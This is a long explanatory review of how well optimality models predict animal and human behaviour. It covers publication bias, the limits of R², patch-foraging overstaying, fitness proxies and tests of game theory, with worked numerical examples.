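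Small studies overstate effects when only their significant results are published. With 25 observations, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to be significant, so the factor appears to explain at least 16 per cent of the variance. If the true correlation is 0.193, the factor explains less than 4 per cent, and every significant result in the right direction overstates the explained variance at least fourfold. Yang and colleagues estimate that effect sizes, as opposed to explained variance, are exaggerated by an average factor of 2.7 before the correction and 4.4 after it.

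Two signs of publication bias are that small studies report larger effects than big ones and that reported effects shrink over the years. Each was statistically significant in only about one in six of the 87 meta-analyses, but both were clear across the whole set. After correction for this bias, 33 of the 50 average effects that had been significant no longer were. Those 33 effects may not be zero, because many of the meta-analyses had too little data to detect the smaller, corrected effects reliably.

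The correction could lower the already low figure for explained variance. Among meta-analyses of correlations, it changed the average by about 0.13. If Møller and Jennions's 0.193 were too high by that much, the true average would be about 0.07, and the main factor would explain less than half a per cent of the variance. This subtraction is crude, because Yang and colleagues studied a different set of meta-analyses and averaged the size of the corrections regardless of direction. But it suggests that the published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

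Yang and colleagues estimated that the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction was only 8 per cent, even after correction. The published direction of an effect is therefore much more trustworthy than its published size, which may be one reason theories in this field predict direction better than value. Publication bias may also work the other way in tests of optimality, because a researcher who wants to show that animals match a predicted value hopes to find no significant difference from it.

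### How R² can misjudge an optimality model

A researcher who calculates R² for an optimality model directly can still go wrong. The patch habitats with travel times of 10 and 40 minutes, where the marginal value theorem predicts stays of 10 and 20 minutes, are an example.

Suppose that in the first habitat half the foragers leave at once and half stay 20 minutes, while in the second habitat half stay 10 minutes and half stay 30. The averages are 10 and 20 minutes, exactly as predicted, and the standard deviation in each habitat is 10 minutes. Each average is 5 minutes from the overall mean of 15, so the difference between habitats contributes 5², or 25, to the variance. The spread within habitats contributes 10², or 100. The model therefore explains 25 of 125, or 20 per cent, of the variance.

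Now suppose that every forager stays exactly 15 minutes in the first habitat and exactly 30 in the second. Each stay is half as long again as it should be. Because the observed stays rise in perfect proportion to the predicted ones, the squared correlation is 100 per cent, although every prediction is wrong. R² calculated from the prediction errors comes out very differently. The errors are 5 and 10 minutes, and their squares add up to 125. The observed stays each differ from their mean of 22.5 by 7.5 minutes, and those squares add up to 112.5. So

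R² = 1 − 125/112.5 = −0.11

A negative R² means that the model's predictions were further off than a guess of 22.5 minutes for everyone would have been.

| Behaviour | Squared correlation | R² from prediction errors | Food lost, 10 minutes' travel | Food lost, 40 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on average, widely scattered | 20% | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Always half as long again as predicted | 100% | −11% | 4% | 4% |

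The last two columns compare each forager's intake with the best possible rate, assuming that a scattered forager alternates between its short and long stays. The foragers that match the predicted averages lose far more food than those that are always wrong. Neither version of R² measures how well the animals do, because the amount of food lost through an error depends on the shape of the payoff curve.

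The figures in Peek and colleagues' survey behave like the squared correlation here. A regression uses the line that best fits the observed stays, and a comparison of groups uses each group's own average, so both would explain 100 per cent of the variance in the second example without any theory of foraging. An optimality model with independently measured inputs is not fitted to the observed stays in this way.

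R² also depends on the range of conditions. If the second habitat had 160 minutes of travel, the predicted stay would be 40 minutes. With the same scatter around correctly predicted averages, the model would explain 69 per cent of the variance instead of 20, although its errors would be no smaller. At the other extreme, many optimality models predict a single best value for a species, and a correct prediction then gives an R² of zero.

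### Irreducible noise and unreliable measurement

No model can be expected to explain everything. Some of the variation is irreducible noise, which no model could predict from the information measured. Suppose a researcher times many foragers in the two original habitats, several times each. Their average stays are 10 and 20 minutes, and the total variance is again 125, made up as follows:

| Source of variation in recorded stays | Variance |
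|---|---|
| Travel time | 25 |
| Lasting differences between foragers | 40 |
| Changes in each forager from one visit to the next | 35 |
| Errors in timing | 25 |

A model that uses only travel time can explain at most 25 of the 125, or 20 per cent. A model that also includes which forager is in the patch could reach 52 per cent. If the researcher measured hunger before each visit, a better model might explain some of the remaining 35. No information about the animals would help to predict the timing errors, so no model can explain more than 80 per cent. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on what the researcher has measured.

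In *Apples-to-apples in a fruit-salad science*, Schauber (2017) recommends that ecologists correct for unreliable measurement before comparing explained variance between studies. The correction, called disattenuation, is common in psychological testing, but he says ecologists have largely ignored it. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that is not error. Here it is 100/125, or 0.8. Dividing the explained 20 per cent by 0.8 gives 25 per cent, the share the model would have explained with perfect timing. If the travel times were also unreliable, the researcher would divide by their reliability as well.

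A researcher can estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice, or sometimes from theory. Greeff and Newman's simulated fig wasps serve a similar purpose. Dividing the real wasps' r² of about 16 per cent by the simulated wasps' 15 per cent gives 105 per cent. The true value can't exceed 100 per cent, but the result can because both numbers are estimates. The correction also doesn't account for the real mothers' consistent shortage of sons, because the correlation doesn't measure it.

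A more serious danger is counting too much as noise. A researcher who timed each forager only once couldn't tell lasting differences between foragers from passing changes or timing errors. She might treat all 100 units within the habitats as noise and conclude that the model had explained everything there was to explain. But if some foragers always leave too early and others always stay too long, that is evidence against the model, as Orzack and Sober argued.

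Averaging has a similar effect. Schauber points out that studies of large areas or long periods tend to report higher R² than studies of individuals or small plots. If the researcher compared the averages of groups of 25 foragers instead of single stays, the variance within each habitat would fall from 100 to 4, and the same model would explain 86 per cent of the variance. Averaging may account for some of the difference between a 5 per cent result and an 80 per cent result.

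### The figure that would settle the question

To find out how much optimality models explain about behaviour, an analyst would have to pool tests of the models, selected regardless of whether the models succeeded. Each test would need repeated records of individual animals and predictions based on independently measured inputs. The analyst would calculate R² from the prediction errors and compare it with the highest R² any model could achieve with the same information. (Economists use a related ratio called completeness.) The analyst would also have to report the average error and its direction, because R² can't be used to judge models that predict a single value.

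Nobody appears to have published an overall figure for how much of the variance in observed behaviour optimal-agent models explain. Stephens and Krebs looked at 125 foraging studies that tested such models and counted 11 with a quantitative fit, but this count doesn't measure explained variance. Stephens adds that they accepted each study's own interpretation of its results, and that critics have disputed some of the 11.

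*Sex-ratio adjustment when relatives interact* (West, Shuker and Sheldon, 2005) comes closer in another way, by comparing how strongly different species adjust the sex ratio of their offspring when relatives compete or cooperate. Even species whose method of determining sex might be expected to prevent adjustment shifted consistently in the predicted direction. Vertebrates with sex chromosomes adjusted less than wasps and other invertebrates whose sons come from unfertilised eggs. But the vertebrates were mostly responding to the help that offspring give their relatives, while the invertebrates were responding to competition, so the comparison can't show whether the chromosomes or a weaker response to help explains the difference. It also doesn't measure how close each species comes to the optimal ratio, since a species can adjust strongly and still miss it.

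Greeff and Newman's study has most of what a pooled analysis would need: a numerical prediction, data on individual mothers, a ceiling for the correlation and an average error. But it covers one species, and each mother laid in one fig, so it can't separate lasting differences between mothers from chance. Orzack and Sober found two sets of repeated measurements. Unless many more now exist, biologists would have to collect new data to calculate the figure.

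## Whether foraging animals miss the optimum at random or in one direction

Foragers that leave a food patch too early or too late at random can still stay for the optimal time on average, but if most of them stay too long, their errors are biased. Random errors can come from many small causes, while a bias suggests that the animals share some influence that the model leaves out.

### Nonacs's survey

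Nonacs (2001) surveyed studies that had compared how long animals stayed in food patches with the numerical predictions of the marginal value theorem. In the 26 studies where he could judge the direction of any error, animals stayed too long in 19, left too early in 2, erred about equally in both directions in 2 and matched the prediction in 3. In another 7 studies, the behaviour could not have been optimal, but he couldn't tell whether the animals stayed too long or left too early. Tree sparrows, for instance, spent about as long in poor patches as in rich ones.

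Crowley, DeVries and Sih (1990) ran one of the 19. They stocked four patches in a pond equally and made bluegill sunfish visit them in turn. The fish varied a great deal, but on average they stayed 4 to 157 per cent longer than predicted. Cassini and colleagues (1990) gave guinea pigs and armadillos two patches, one better than the other. The animals stayed too long in 10 of 21 trials in the better environment and in 5 of 21 in the poorer one, and they never left too early. Starlings came closest to the theorem in 1994, when 11 of 12 birds stayed as long as it predicted.

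If each of the 21 one-sided results had been equally likely to fall in either direction, a split as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur about once in 4,500 surveys. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because pigeons account for three of the 19 results, and starlings, blue jays and guinea pigs for two each. But the 19 cover more than a dozen species, including ducks, bats, lizards, beetles and wasps.

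Nonacs did not check the assumptions and calculations in these studies, and researchers can also introduce bias. For example, Cowie's first prediction for great tits was too short because it left out the energy the birds used in travelling and searching. If many researchers left out this energy use, some of the 19 results reflect their shared mistake rather than a mistake by the animals.

Averages can also hide errors that differ between individuals or between patches. Some fruit flies consistently stayed too long in a tree while others left too early, so no single influence can explain all their errors. Great tits in a 1984 experiment left rich patches too soon and poor ones too late. Foragers that can't tell at first how good a patch is should do this, because they will treat every patch as closer to average than it is. The review *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in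 animals* lists four bird and five mammal species that favour richer patches but still underuse them compared with poor ones.

### How imprecision can produce a bias

Foragers can miss the optimum in a consistent direction even when the model includes every relevant payoff. Leaving a patch too early reduces a forager's payoff more than leaving too late by the same amount, so a softmax forager overstays on average, and a forager that can't avoid errors may do best to aim to leave later than the optimum.

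Suppose a forager can't control its stay exactly, and is equally likely to leave six minutes earlier or later than it intends. In the habitat with 10 minutes of travel, if it aims for the textbook optimum of 10 minutes, it will stay for 4 or 16 minutes and gather 2.25 units a minute on average. If it aims for 13, it will stay for 7 or 19 and gather 2.32. So this forager does best to overstay by three minutes on average.

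Cash-Padgett and Hayden (2020), in *Behavioural variability contributes to over-staying in patchy foraging*, tested three rhesus macaques on a computerised patch game and concluded that the monkeys' imprecision accounts for part of their overstaying. Three animals are too few to show how large that part usually is.

### A simulation in which longer stays are optimal

Nonacs preferred another explanation, that the theorem assumes animals are all in the same condition and do nothing but feed. He used a simulation to find how long a forager should stay in a patch if it can also starve, meet a predator, raise young or look for a mate.

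Each patch in the simulation has 20 hiding places. Rich patches start with 12 prey items, medium ones with 8 and poor ones with 4. The forager searches one place at random in each time step. A prey item brings 5 units of energy, and staying alive uses 1 unit per step. The forager can store up to 50 units and starves at zero.

Predators lie in wait in some patches and kill any forager they meet. The risk of meeting one is 10 per cent in the forager's first step in a patch, 4.5 per cent in its fifth and 1.7 per cent in its tenth. The risk falls because a forager that has survived for a while is probably in a patch without a predator. Moving to another patch uses an extra unit of energy, carries a 5 per cent risk of death, and exposes the forager to the 10 per cent risk again.

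Nonacs calculated the best policy by working backwards from the last of 250 steps. At each step, he compared the value of staying in the patch with that of leaving, for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and time in the patch. He did this for three payoffs: survival, food delivered to offspring, and matings. He then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed the best policy and 20,000 that followed the marginal value theorem. The table gives the second group's fitness as a percentage of the first's.

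| Conditions | Survival | Offspring | Matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| Main version, with risk falling during a stay | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Main version with a tenth of the risk | 75% | 79% | 97% |
| Constant risk in every patch | 78% | 96% | 84% |

The best policy was consistently to stay longer than the theorem predicts. A patch that has proved safe works as a refuge, so a forager may do well to stay after the food has run low. Nonacs checked this by adding a true refuge, with no food and no predators. When survival was the payoff, foragers in the main version spent only 0.5 per cent of their time there. They spent 48 per cent there when the risk in a patch never fell.

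In Nonacs's model, foragers with large reserves also generally left less food behind, because they could stay in a poor but safe patch while hungry ones had to move on. This fits one of the experiments in the survey, in which Kamil, Misthal and Stephens (1993) found that blue jays kept searching an empty patch for longer if they had eaten beforehand. But robust satisficing, in which a forager guards against falling short of what it needs, predicts the same result, so the experiment isn't evidence for Nonacs's model over robust satisficing.

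The simulation shows that overstaying can be optimal, but not that it was optimal for the animals in the survey, because Nonacs did not fit the model to any of them. Most of the studies hadn't recorded the animals' reserves or their exposure to predators. Only 4 of the 19 studies that found overstaying took place in the field. The others used laboratories, aviaries, tanks, ponds or cages, where the animals probably faced little or no danger. Nonacs's explanation applies to those studies only if the animals kept habits acquired in the wild or inherited from their species' past.

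Adding predators to a model can also shorten the best stay. In Joel Brown's 1988 model, a forager leaves a patch when its intake no longer makes up for the energy it uses, the danger it faces and the other activities it forgoes. Kangaroo rats and fox squirrels used patches less when the danger was greater, as the model predicts. In the habitat with 10 minutes of travel, suppose that travel is safe but each minute of feeding carries a danger that the forager would give up half a unit of food to avoid. The best stay then falls from 10 minutes to about 9. If the danger is on the journey instead, the best stay gets longer. Researchers can therefore attribute overstaying to predation risk only if someone has measured where the risk lies.

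Nonacs offers a prediction that could test his account. Rattlesnakes wait in ambush, so a desert rodent that fears them should stay longer in each patch. Owls move around, so a rodent that fears them gains nothing by staying put and should spend more time in its burrow. In his model, even foragers that know exactly how good each patch is sometimes underuse the rich ones, for example when the best patches are also the most dangerous. This pattern, which biologists attribute to incomplete information, may therefore have another cause.

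### Errors in choosing what to eat

Foragers can also err in two directions when choosing food, by refusing items they should take or taking items they should leave. Stephens and Krebs's tally covers diet as well as patches, but we can't tell from a count of fits which way the foragers erred.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, offered great tits two types of mealworm in random order on a conveyor belt and varied how often the worms arrived. In 95 per cent of cases the birds ate the more profitable type when they met it. But in 77 per cent of cases their treatment of the less profitable type did not differ statistically from attacking it every time, which is optimal under the prey model only when better prey is scarce. Failure to find a difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that the birds' usual error was to accept too much.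 Overstaying in a patch is a similar error, because in both cases the animal takes the food in front of it when it would do better to look for more.

This error can reduce intake only slightly. The predator that meets a beetle for every 10 minutes of searching should ignore ants. If it meets ants equally often and eats them all, its intake falls by 10 per cent, from 0.83 to 0.75 units a minute. If it meets an ant only once in 40 minutes of searching, eating every ant reduces its intake by 3 per cent. So the number of ants doesn't affect the best choice, but it strongly affects how much intake the predator loses by eating them.

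In a 2001 review, Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen concluded that diet theory generally works well when the prey can't move, as with seeds or clams, and often fails when it can. Mobile prey differ in how often a predator meets them and how often they escape, and those differences can affect the predator's diet more than its choices do. Suppose a fish attacks everything it meets, and meets slow and fast prey equally often, but catches 80 per cent of the slow ones and 20 per cent of the fast. Four-fifths of its diet will be slow prey, even though it has no preference. Stephens gives a related reason to distrust studies of stomach contents. A forager also influences which prey it meets, by where it goes and whether it looks up or down, but the prey model covers only what it does after the meeting. A failed prediction about stomach contents may therefore be weak evidence that the animal chose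 badly.

### People who overstay

People also overstay in computer games, where no predator threatens them. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging* (Le Heron and colleagues, 2020), 39 young adults collected milk from a series of fields. The flow of milk slowed the longer they stayed, moving to a new field took six seconds, and more milk earned a larger bonus. The players changed how long they stayed with the quality of the field and of the farm, in the directions the marginal value theorem predicts. But they all stayed too long, by 8.0 seconds on average.

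Under the game's settings, the best stay averages about 10 seconds. A player who left every field 8 seconds late would stay about 80 per cent too long on average but collect only about 8 per cent less milk.

Le Heron and colleagues then subtracted each player's average stay and compared the effects of different fields with the optimum. This is a fair way to test whether people respond to changes by the right amount, but it can't show that they forage optimally, because it removes the error they all made.

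Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed these data together with a berry-picking game played by 29 people and an experiment on eight rats. They found overstaying in all three. Even in the same kind of patch and environment, the length of an individual's stay varied a lot from visit to visit, with a standard deviation typically 20 to 50 per cent of the average stay. This variation was no smaller in the second half of the time in an environment than in the first, whereas it should have shrunk if it arose because the subjects were still learning about the environment.

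Scholey and colleagues modelled the decision as a softmax choice between staying and leaving. At each step, with current reward r, the probability of leaving is

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + B × r))

Here c is a bias that doesn't depend on reward, and B sets how strongly the forager weighs the reward. Suppose c is −5 and B is 0.25. The probability of leaving is 8 per cent when the patch yields 30 units a step, 50 per cent at 20 and 92 per cent at 10. If B rises to 0.4, the probability doesn't reach 50 per cent until the yield falls to 12.5. So a forager that gives the current reward too much weight will overstay, even if it knows everything about the environment.

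The model reproduced both the average stays and their variation. It also correctly implied that, in the two human games, stays would vary no more in rich patches than in poor ones, although people stayed longer in the rich ones. It explains the bias less well. Scholey and colleagues estimated B from the stays, so saying that B is too high is close to saying that people stay too long.

They list several other explanations for staying too long in a patch. People and rats may value food now over food after a journey, or dislike leaving a patch where they have already spent time. They may want to avoid the risk that the next patch will be worse. Or they may underestimate how good the other patches are. Calcagno and colleagues prove that improving one type of patch shortens the best stay in all the others, so a forager that underestimates the other patches should stay too long in the current one.

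Misunderstanding the task seems a less likely cause of overstaying. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people overstayed but gerbils did not. The experimenters had told the people beforehand that trying to find every reward would harm their results, and they showed no sign of confusion in training or in their answers afterwards. The size of the bias also depends on the task. In the berry-picking experiments of *Research on re-searching*, people who could leave when they liked left close to the predicted point, with only some overstaying.

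*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* puts the best stay in a patch at 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' early visits were near or below these times, but their visits grew longer as each session went on, in some conditions to nearly twice the optimum. If the rats had still been learning the task, their timing should have improved. Filling up on the reward could explain the change, and would match the blue jays that overstayed more after a meal.

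In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, a large sample of rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short and left too early when it was long. They adjusted to the delay, but by too little. Neither a general fear of moving nor a preference for immediate food would produce early departures, so at least some errors need a different explanation from the one that fits most of Nonacs's survey.

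### How little a near miss costs

In the habitat with 10 minutes of travel, staying 15 minutes instead of 10 cuts a forager's intake by 4 per cent, from 2.5 units a minute to 2.4. Any stay between 6 minutes 40 seconds and 15 minutes keeps the loss to 4 per cent or less.

A forager would find it hard to correct such an error by learning. Suppose the food from each patch varies randomly with a standard deviation of 15 units. To detect the difference between 2.5 and 2.4 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), the forager would have to try each length of stay about 370 times, which would take about 280 hours. By then the patches would probably have changed. Larger errors are easier to notice, and one of the wasps in Nonacs's survey spent less time in poor patches as it gained experience.

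As with the fig wasps' sex ratios, natural selection could in principle remove a disadvantage far smaller than 4 per cent, but only in a large population and a stable environment. A small disadvantage therefore explains a lasting error best when the optimal length of stay keeps changing or animals have to learn it for themselves.

The flat peak also explains the size of the errors better than their direction. Stays that lose no more than 4 per cent of intake range from 3 minutes 20 seconds below the optimum to 5 minutes above it. A forager equally likely to stay for any time in that range would average just under 11 minutes, a small bias towards staying too long. A forager in this habitat that made the bluegills' worst average error, 157 per cent, would stay for nearly 26 minutes and lose 19 per cent of its intake, which is too much to explain by indifference to small losses.

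All these losses are calculated with food per minute as the payoff. In the main version of Nonacs's simulation, where the payoff is survival, the forager that leaves when the theorem recommends loses 79 per cent of its fitness. Staying longer than the theorem recommends can therefore make little difference to food per minute but a large difference to survival, so a researcher can't call an error trivial without knowing which payoff applies.

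### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nonacs and Dill defend optimal foraging theory as a source of rival hypotheses that researchers can test against each other. Overstaying has at least three explanations to test this way: a bias in how animals decide, a payoff missing from the model, and incentives too weak to correct the error. Most experiments so far have varied the food or the travel time, and in most of those conditions longer stays than the model predicts are consistent with all three explanations.

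An experimenter working with people could change the incentives without changing the patch. One group would play a game with the gain curve used above, with seconds in place of minutes, and earn money for every unit. A second group would earn money only for units beyond an average of 2 per second, but at five times the rate. Perfect players would stay 10 seconds and earn the same amount in either group. A player who stayed 15 seconds would lose 4 per cent of the money in the first group and 20 per cent in the second. If weak incentives cause overstaying, the second group should overstay less once its members have seen how much money they lose by it, but if the cause is a fixed bias in the decision, both groups should overstay equally.

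To look for a missing payoff, the experimenter would hold the food constant and vary something else. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, another study in which rats overstayed, calls for experiments of this kind. With rodents, the experimenter could remove cover from the route between patches in one condition and from the patches in another. If the animal is giving up food for safety, it should stay longer in the first condition and leave sooner in the second, and a model that includes the measured value of safety should predict both stays. If the cause is a bias, the animal would still overstay by the same amount in both conditions after the model had allowed for danger. In a computer game, the missing payoff might be effort, which the experimenter could vary by making players press a key to stay instead of to leave.

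The incentive test is harder to run on animals because they can't be told a pay rule. The experimenter would instead have to change how intake declines during a stay in the patch. If intake starts at 7.5 units a minute and falls by half a unit each minute, the best stay is still 10 minutes and still yields 50 units, but an animal that stays 15 minutes now loses 10 per cent instead of 4. An animal that tolerates a 4 per cent loss should cut its stay from 15 minutes to 13. But an animal with a fixed bias might cut its stay too. If it always waits until its intake has dropped to 1.6 units a minute, it will leave the original patch after 15 minutes and the new one after about 12. The experimenter would need many visits by each animal to tell 12 minutes from 13, and could use the same records to check whether the least precise animals overstay the most, as they should if they are allowing for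 their own errors.

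## Whether the payoff measure or the optimality assumption is at fault

Testing an optimality model means testing both that the agent maximises a payoff and that the modeller has measured that payoff correctly. Foragers that stay in a patch longer than would maximise food per minute may be poor at maximising food, or they may be good at maximising food and safety together. The failed prediction alone doesn't show which claim is false. Researchers will also always have other explanations to consider. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, quotes a line from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, that infinitely many rational hypotheses can explain any given phenomenon.

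### How a poor proxy hides good choices

Suppose that birds divide their time among many patches, and that the time they spend in a patch correlates 0.7 with what an hour there adds to their fitness. Fitness value then accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in time. The researcher can't measure fitness value, so she measures energy, which correlates 0.5 with it. With every quantity in units of its own standard deviation,

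energy = 0.5 × fitness value + error

If the error has nothing to do with how long the birds stay, only the fitness term links energy to time, and the correlation between time and energy is

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Squaring this gives 12 per cent, so the researcher explains a quarter of what she would have explained with the right payoff, although the birds' behaviour is the same. Measuring energy more accurately wouldn't help, because the error consists of everything else that affects fitness, such as danger.

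The multiplication is valid if the birds respond to overall fitness value and otherwise err at random. It fails if they respond specifically to energy, for instance because they can smell food but can't see the hawk. Their mistakes then follow energy, which raises the correlation between time and energy above 0.35. When the other two correlations are 0.7 and 0.5, this correlation can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. At the upper limit, energy would explain 94 per cent of the variance, and the researcher would think the birds almost perfect. At the lower limit, the birds fear hawks so much that they tend to avoid the patches with the most food. A researcher therefore can't correct a low figure by dividing it by the proxy's correlation with fitness unless she knows that the proxy's errors are independent of the behaviour.

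A poor proxy can also shift the predicted optimum, even when it correlates highly with the true payoff. In the patch habitat with 10 minutes of travel, suppose again that a minute of travel uses one more unit of energy than a minute of searching. Across stays of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes, the gross and net rates of intake correlate at 0.94. But the gross rate peaks at 10 minutes and the net rate at 12.2, so a researcher who used the gross rate would wrongly conclude that a forager that perfectly maximised its net rate had stayed about a fifth too long.

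### From food to descendants

The usual proxy in foraging models is energy gained per unit of time over the long run. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, explain that maximising this rate also minimises the loss of other opportunities.

Even "energy per unit of time" can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose one feeder always delivers an item after 10 seconds, while another takes either 2 or 18 seconds, equally often. Over the long run, both deliver an average of one item every 10 seconds. But if a bird calculates a rate for each item and then averages those rates, it gets 0.28 items a second for the variable feeder and 0.10 for the steady one. A bird that maximised this average would strongly prefer the variable feeder, while one that maximised its long-run rate would have no preference.

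Food is also several steps away from fitness, because it has to become eggs, the eggs have to become adults, and the adults have to breed. Two studies of island birds have measured how well the later steps predict an individual's long-term genetic contribution. Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations, reproductive value, and short‐term metrics*, used a complete family tree of the song sparrows on Mandarte Island in Canada to study 139 birds that hatched between 1992 and 1994 and reached adulthood. They simulated the inheritance of a gene from each bird 8,000 times and measured the bird's contribution as the average number of copies left after 20 years. About 70 per cent of the birds had contributed nothing, including many that had raised young.

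The table applies the multiplication above to their results. Its last two columns show what a researcher would find for a behaviour that has a correlation of 0.7 with long-term contribution, if the proxy's errors were independent of the behaviour.

| Proxy, counted over a lifetime | Correlation with long-term contribution | Correlation with the behaviour | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 0.3–0.4 | 0.21–0.28 | 4–8% |
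| Young alive at 6 or 24 days | 0.4–0.5 | 0.28–0.35 | 8–12% |
| Young alive at one year | 0.6–0.7 | 0.42–0.49 | 18–24% |

House sparrows on Lundy, an island off south-west England, gave a similar result. In *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, Alif, Dunning and colleagues (2022) report that only 14 per cent of the eggs produced a bird that later bred. Counts of a parent's eggs, hatchlings or fledglings had no statistically significant correlation with its long-term contribution. Counts of its recruits, the offspring that later bred, had a significant but not strong correlation. The calculation covered only 42 birds, so it could easily have missed correlations below about 0.3.

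These figures probably make the proxies look worse than they are. Fitness is an expected contribution, while a family tree records the actual one, which depends partly on luck, such as whether grandchildren met a bad winter. The song sparrow population shrank in 1998 and 1999, early enough for some family lines to die out by chance. Part of the gap between recruits and later descendants is therefore irreducible noise, not a defect in counting recruits. Reid and colleagues also found that a bird with twice the average number of young made roughly twice the average contribution, so the proxies were about right on average but unreliable for individuals.

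A proxy for fitness is more misleading when the behaviour under study changes how the proxy relates to fitness. Suppose a pair that lays 9 eggs raises 8 fledglings, of which 15 per cent survive to breed. A pair that lays 12 eggs raises 10 underfed fledglings, of which 10 per cent survive. The larger clutch produces more fledglings but only 1.0 recruits, compared with 1.2 from the smaller clutch. A researcher who counted fledglings would conclude that birds with 9 eggs lay too few. Counting recruits avoids that mistake, but Alif and colleagues point out that a young bird's survival depends partly on its own genes, and a researcher who counts recruits credits that effect to the parent.

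### Knowing the payoff and measuring it

West and colleagues claim that biologists, unlike economists, know the payoff. They mean inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Nonacs, by contrast, suggests that quantitative predictions about foraging fail partly because payoff rates are hard for researchers to measure objectively. Animals have the same problem because they often have to sample places that change, and they may miss the optimum for that reason alone.

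The two claims are compatible, but Nonacs's matters more to anyone testing a foraging model. Evolutionary theory specifies what a proxy should ultimately predict, which allowed the two sparrow studies to assess their proxies. It doesn't specify a particular patch's gain curve or how much food a bird should give up to halve its risk of meeting a hawk. Biologists' advantage is greatest where few steps separate the behaviour from offspring, as with a wasp's sex ratio or the share of eggs that a dung fly fertilises. It is smallest in foraging, which may be one reason foraging models have predicted exact values so poorly.

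### Money in place of utility

Economists have no equivalent of a family tree against which to check their proxies for payoff. Experimenters usually pay people according to their choices and treat the money as the payoff. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) argues that this makes most claimed laboratory refutations of game theory premature.

His example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. Here the proposer has 100 dollars and can offer the responder either 50 or 10. The responder has to accept 50 but can refuse 10, which leaves both with nothing. If both care only about their own money, she will accept 10 because it is better than nothing, and the proposer, foreseeing this, will offer 10. In experiments with ultimatum games, however, many proposers offer a sizeable share and many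 responders reject small offers.

Weibull lists five assumptions behind the prediction:

1. The responder prefers accepting 10 to leaving both players with nothing.
2. She acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows, or is confident enough, that both of these are true.
4. He prefers keeping 90 to keeping 50.
5. He acts on what he knows and prefers.

The experiments show that at least one assumption is false, and the most obvious candidate is the assumption about what the responder prefers. If she would rather see both players get nothing than accept 10, a proposer who knows this and wants money should offer 50, so game theory predicts the equal split.

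If this defence of game theory is accepted, an experimenter who hasn't measured the players' preferences can't use this game to refute or support the theory. The game can end in three ways, so each player can rank the endings in six ways without ties, which makes 36 combinations. Game theory predicts the equal split in 18 of these, an accepted offer of 10 in 9 and a rejected offer of 10 in 9, so every possible result fits some set of preferences.

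Many economists have responded to such experiments by changing the payoff. Gintis (2005) describes models that keep rational choice but assume that people also care about what the other players get. However, a payoff that depends only on the final sums, whether selfish or fair-minded, cannot explain the results of an experiment by Falk and colleagues that Weibull describes. Responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. On this evidence, more responders would accept 10 dollars if the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing.

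Weibull proposes that experimenters find out people's preferences before testing any prediction. Each player would rank all the possible endings of the game. The experimenter would then show everyone the rankings, ask whether anybody wanted to change theirs, and repeat this until nobody did. But people who expect to play afterwards may have a reason to misstate their rankings. The rankings may also never settle, as in Weibull's example of two siblings, where the younger always wants what the elder wants and the elder always wants something different.

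Evidence about how people reason can help where evidence about their preferences is missing. Weibull cites work by Johnson and colleagues, who used software to study what players in bargaining games took into account. Many players made their early choices without considering the later stages at all. This is more direct evidence against the reasoning the model assumes than a rejected offer is, although a player who wants an equal split whatever happens has no need to look ahead.

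### Kacelnik's starlings

Alejandro Kacelnik's 1984 field experiment is a good example of how to compare payoff measures. He trained parent starlings to collect mealworms from a dispenser that delivered each worm more slowly than the last, and he varied the distance between the dispenser and the nest. Because Kacelnik had set the gain curve himself, nobody could adjust it afterwards to make a prediction fit the results. Each candidate payoff measure implied a specific number of worms per trip at each distance.

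Varying the distance helps because payoff measures that give similar predictions for short journeys can give different ones for long journeys. In the patch habitat with 10 minutes of travel, the best stays for gross and net intake are only about two minutes apart, a difference few experiments could detect. When travel takes 40 minutes, the best stay is 20 minutes for gross intake and about 35 minutes for net intake.

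According to Nonacs's survey, the energy available for the chicks' growth was the payoff that best predicted the starlings' behaviour. The survey also reports that the birds varied a great deal and that, by the marginal value theorem's standard, they overstayed more often than they left early. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) states that in the same experiment the theorem accurately predicted how the average catch changed with travel time. Both descriptions can be correct, because behaviour can vary widely around an accurately predicted average and because the theorem's predictions depend on the payoff used.

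Cuthill and colleagues tested a possible explanation for a failed prediction. Their captive starlings had to fly between two perches either 5 or 60 times, in random order, before they could feed. The length of one trip did not predict the length of the next, so a bird maximising its rate of intake should have taken the same number of food items after both. The six birds took more after long trips. The crop, the pouch in which a bird stores food, might still have been partly full after a short trip, leaving less room for more. To test this, the researchers gave six other birds the same trips but used a feeder that delivered five rewards for equal effort and then stopped. These birds took equal numbers after long and short trips. A full crop should have limited them too, so Cuthill and colleagues rejected that explanation and considered others.

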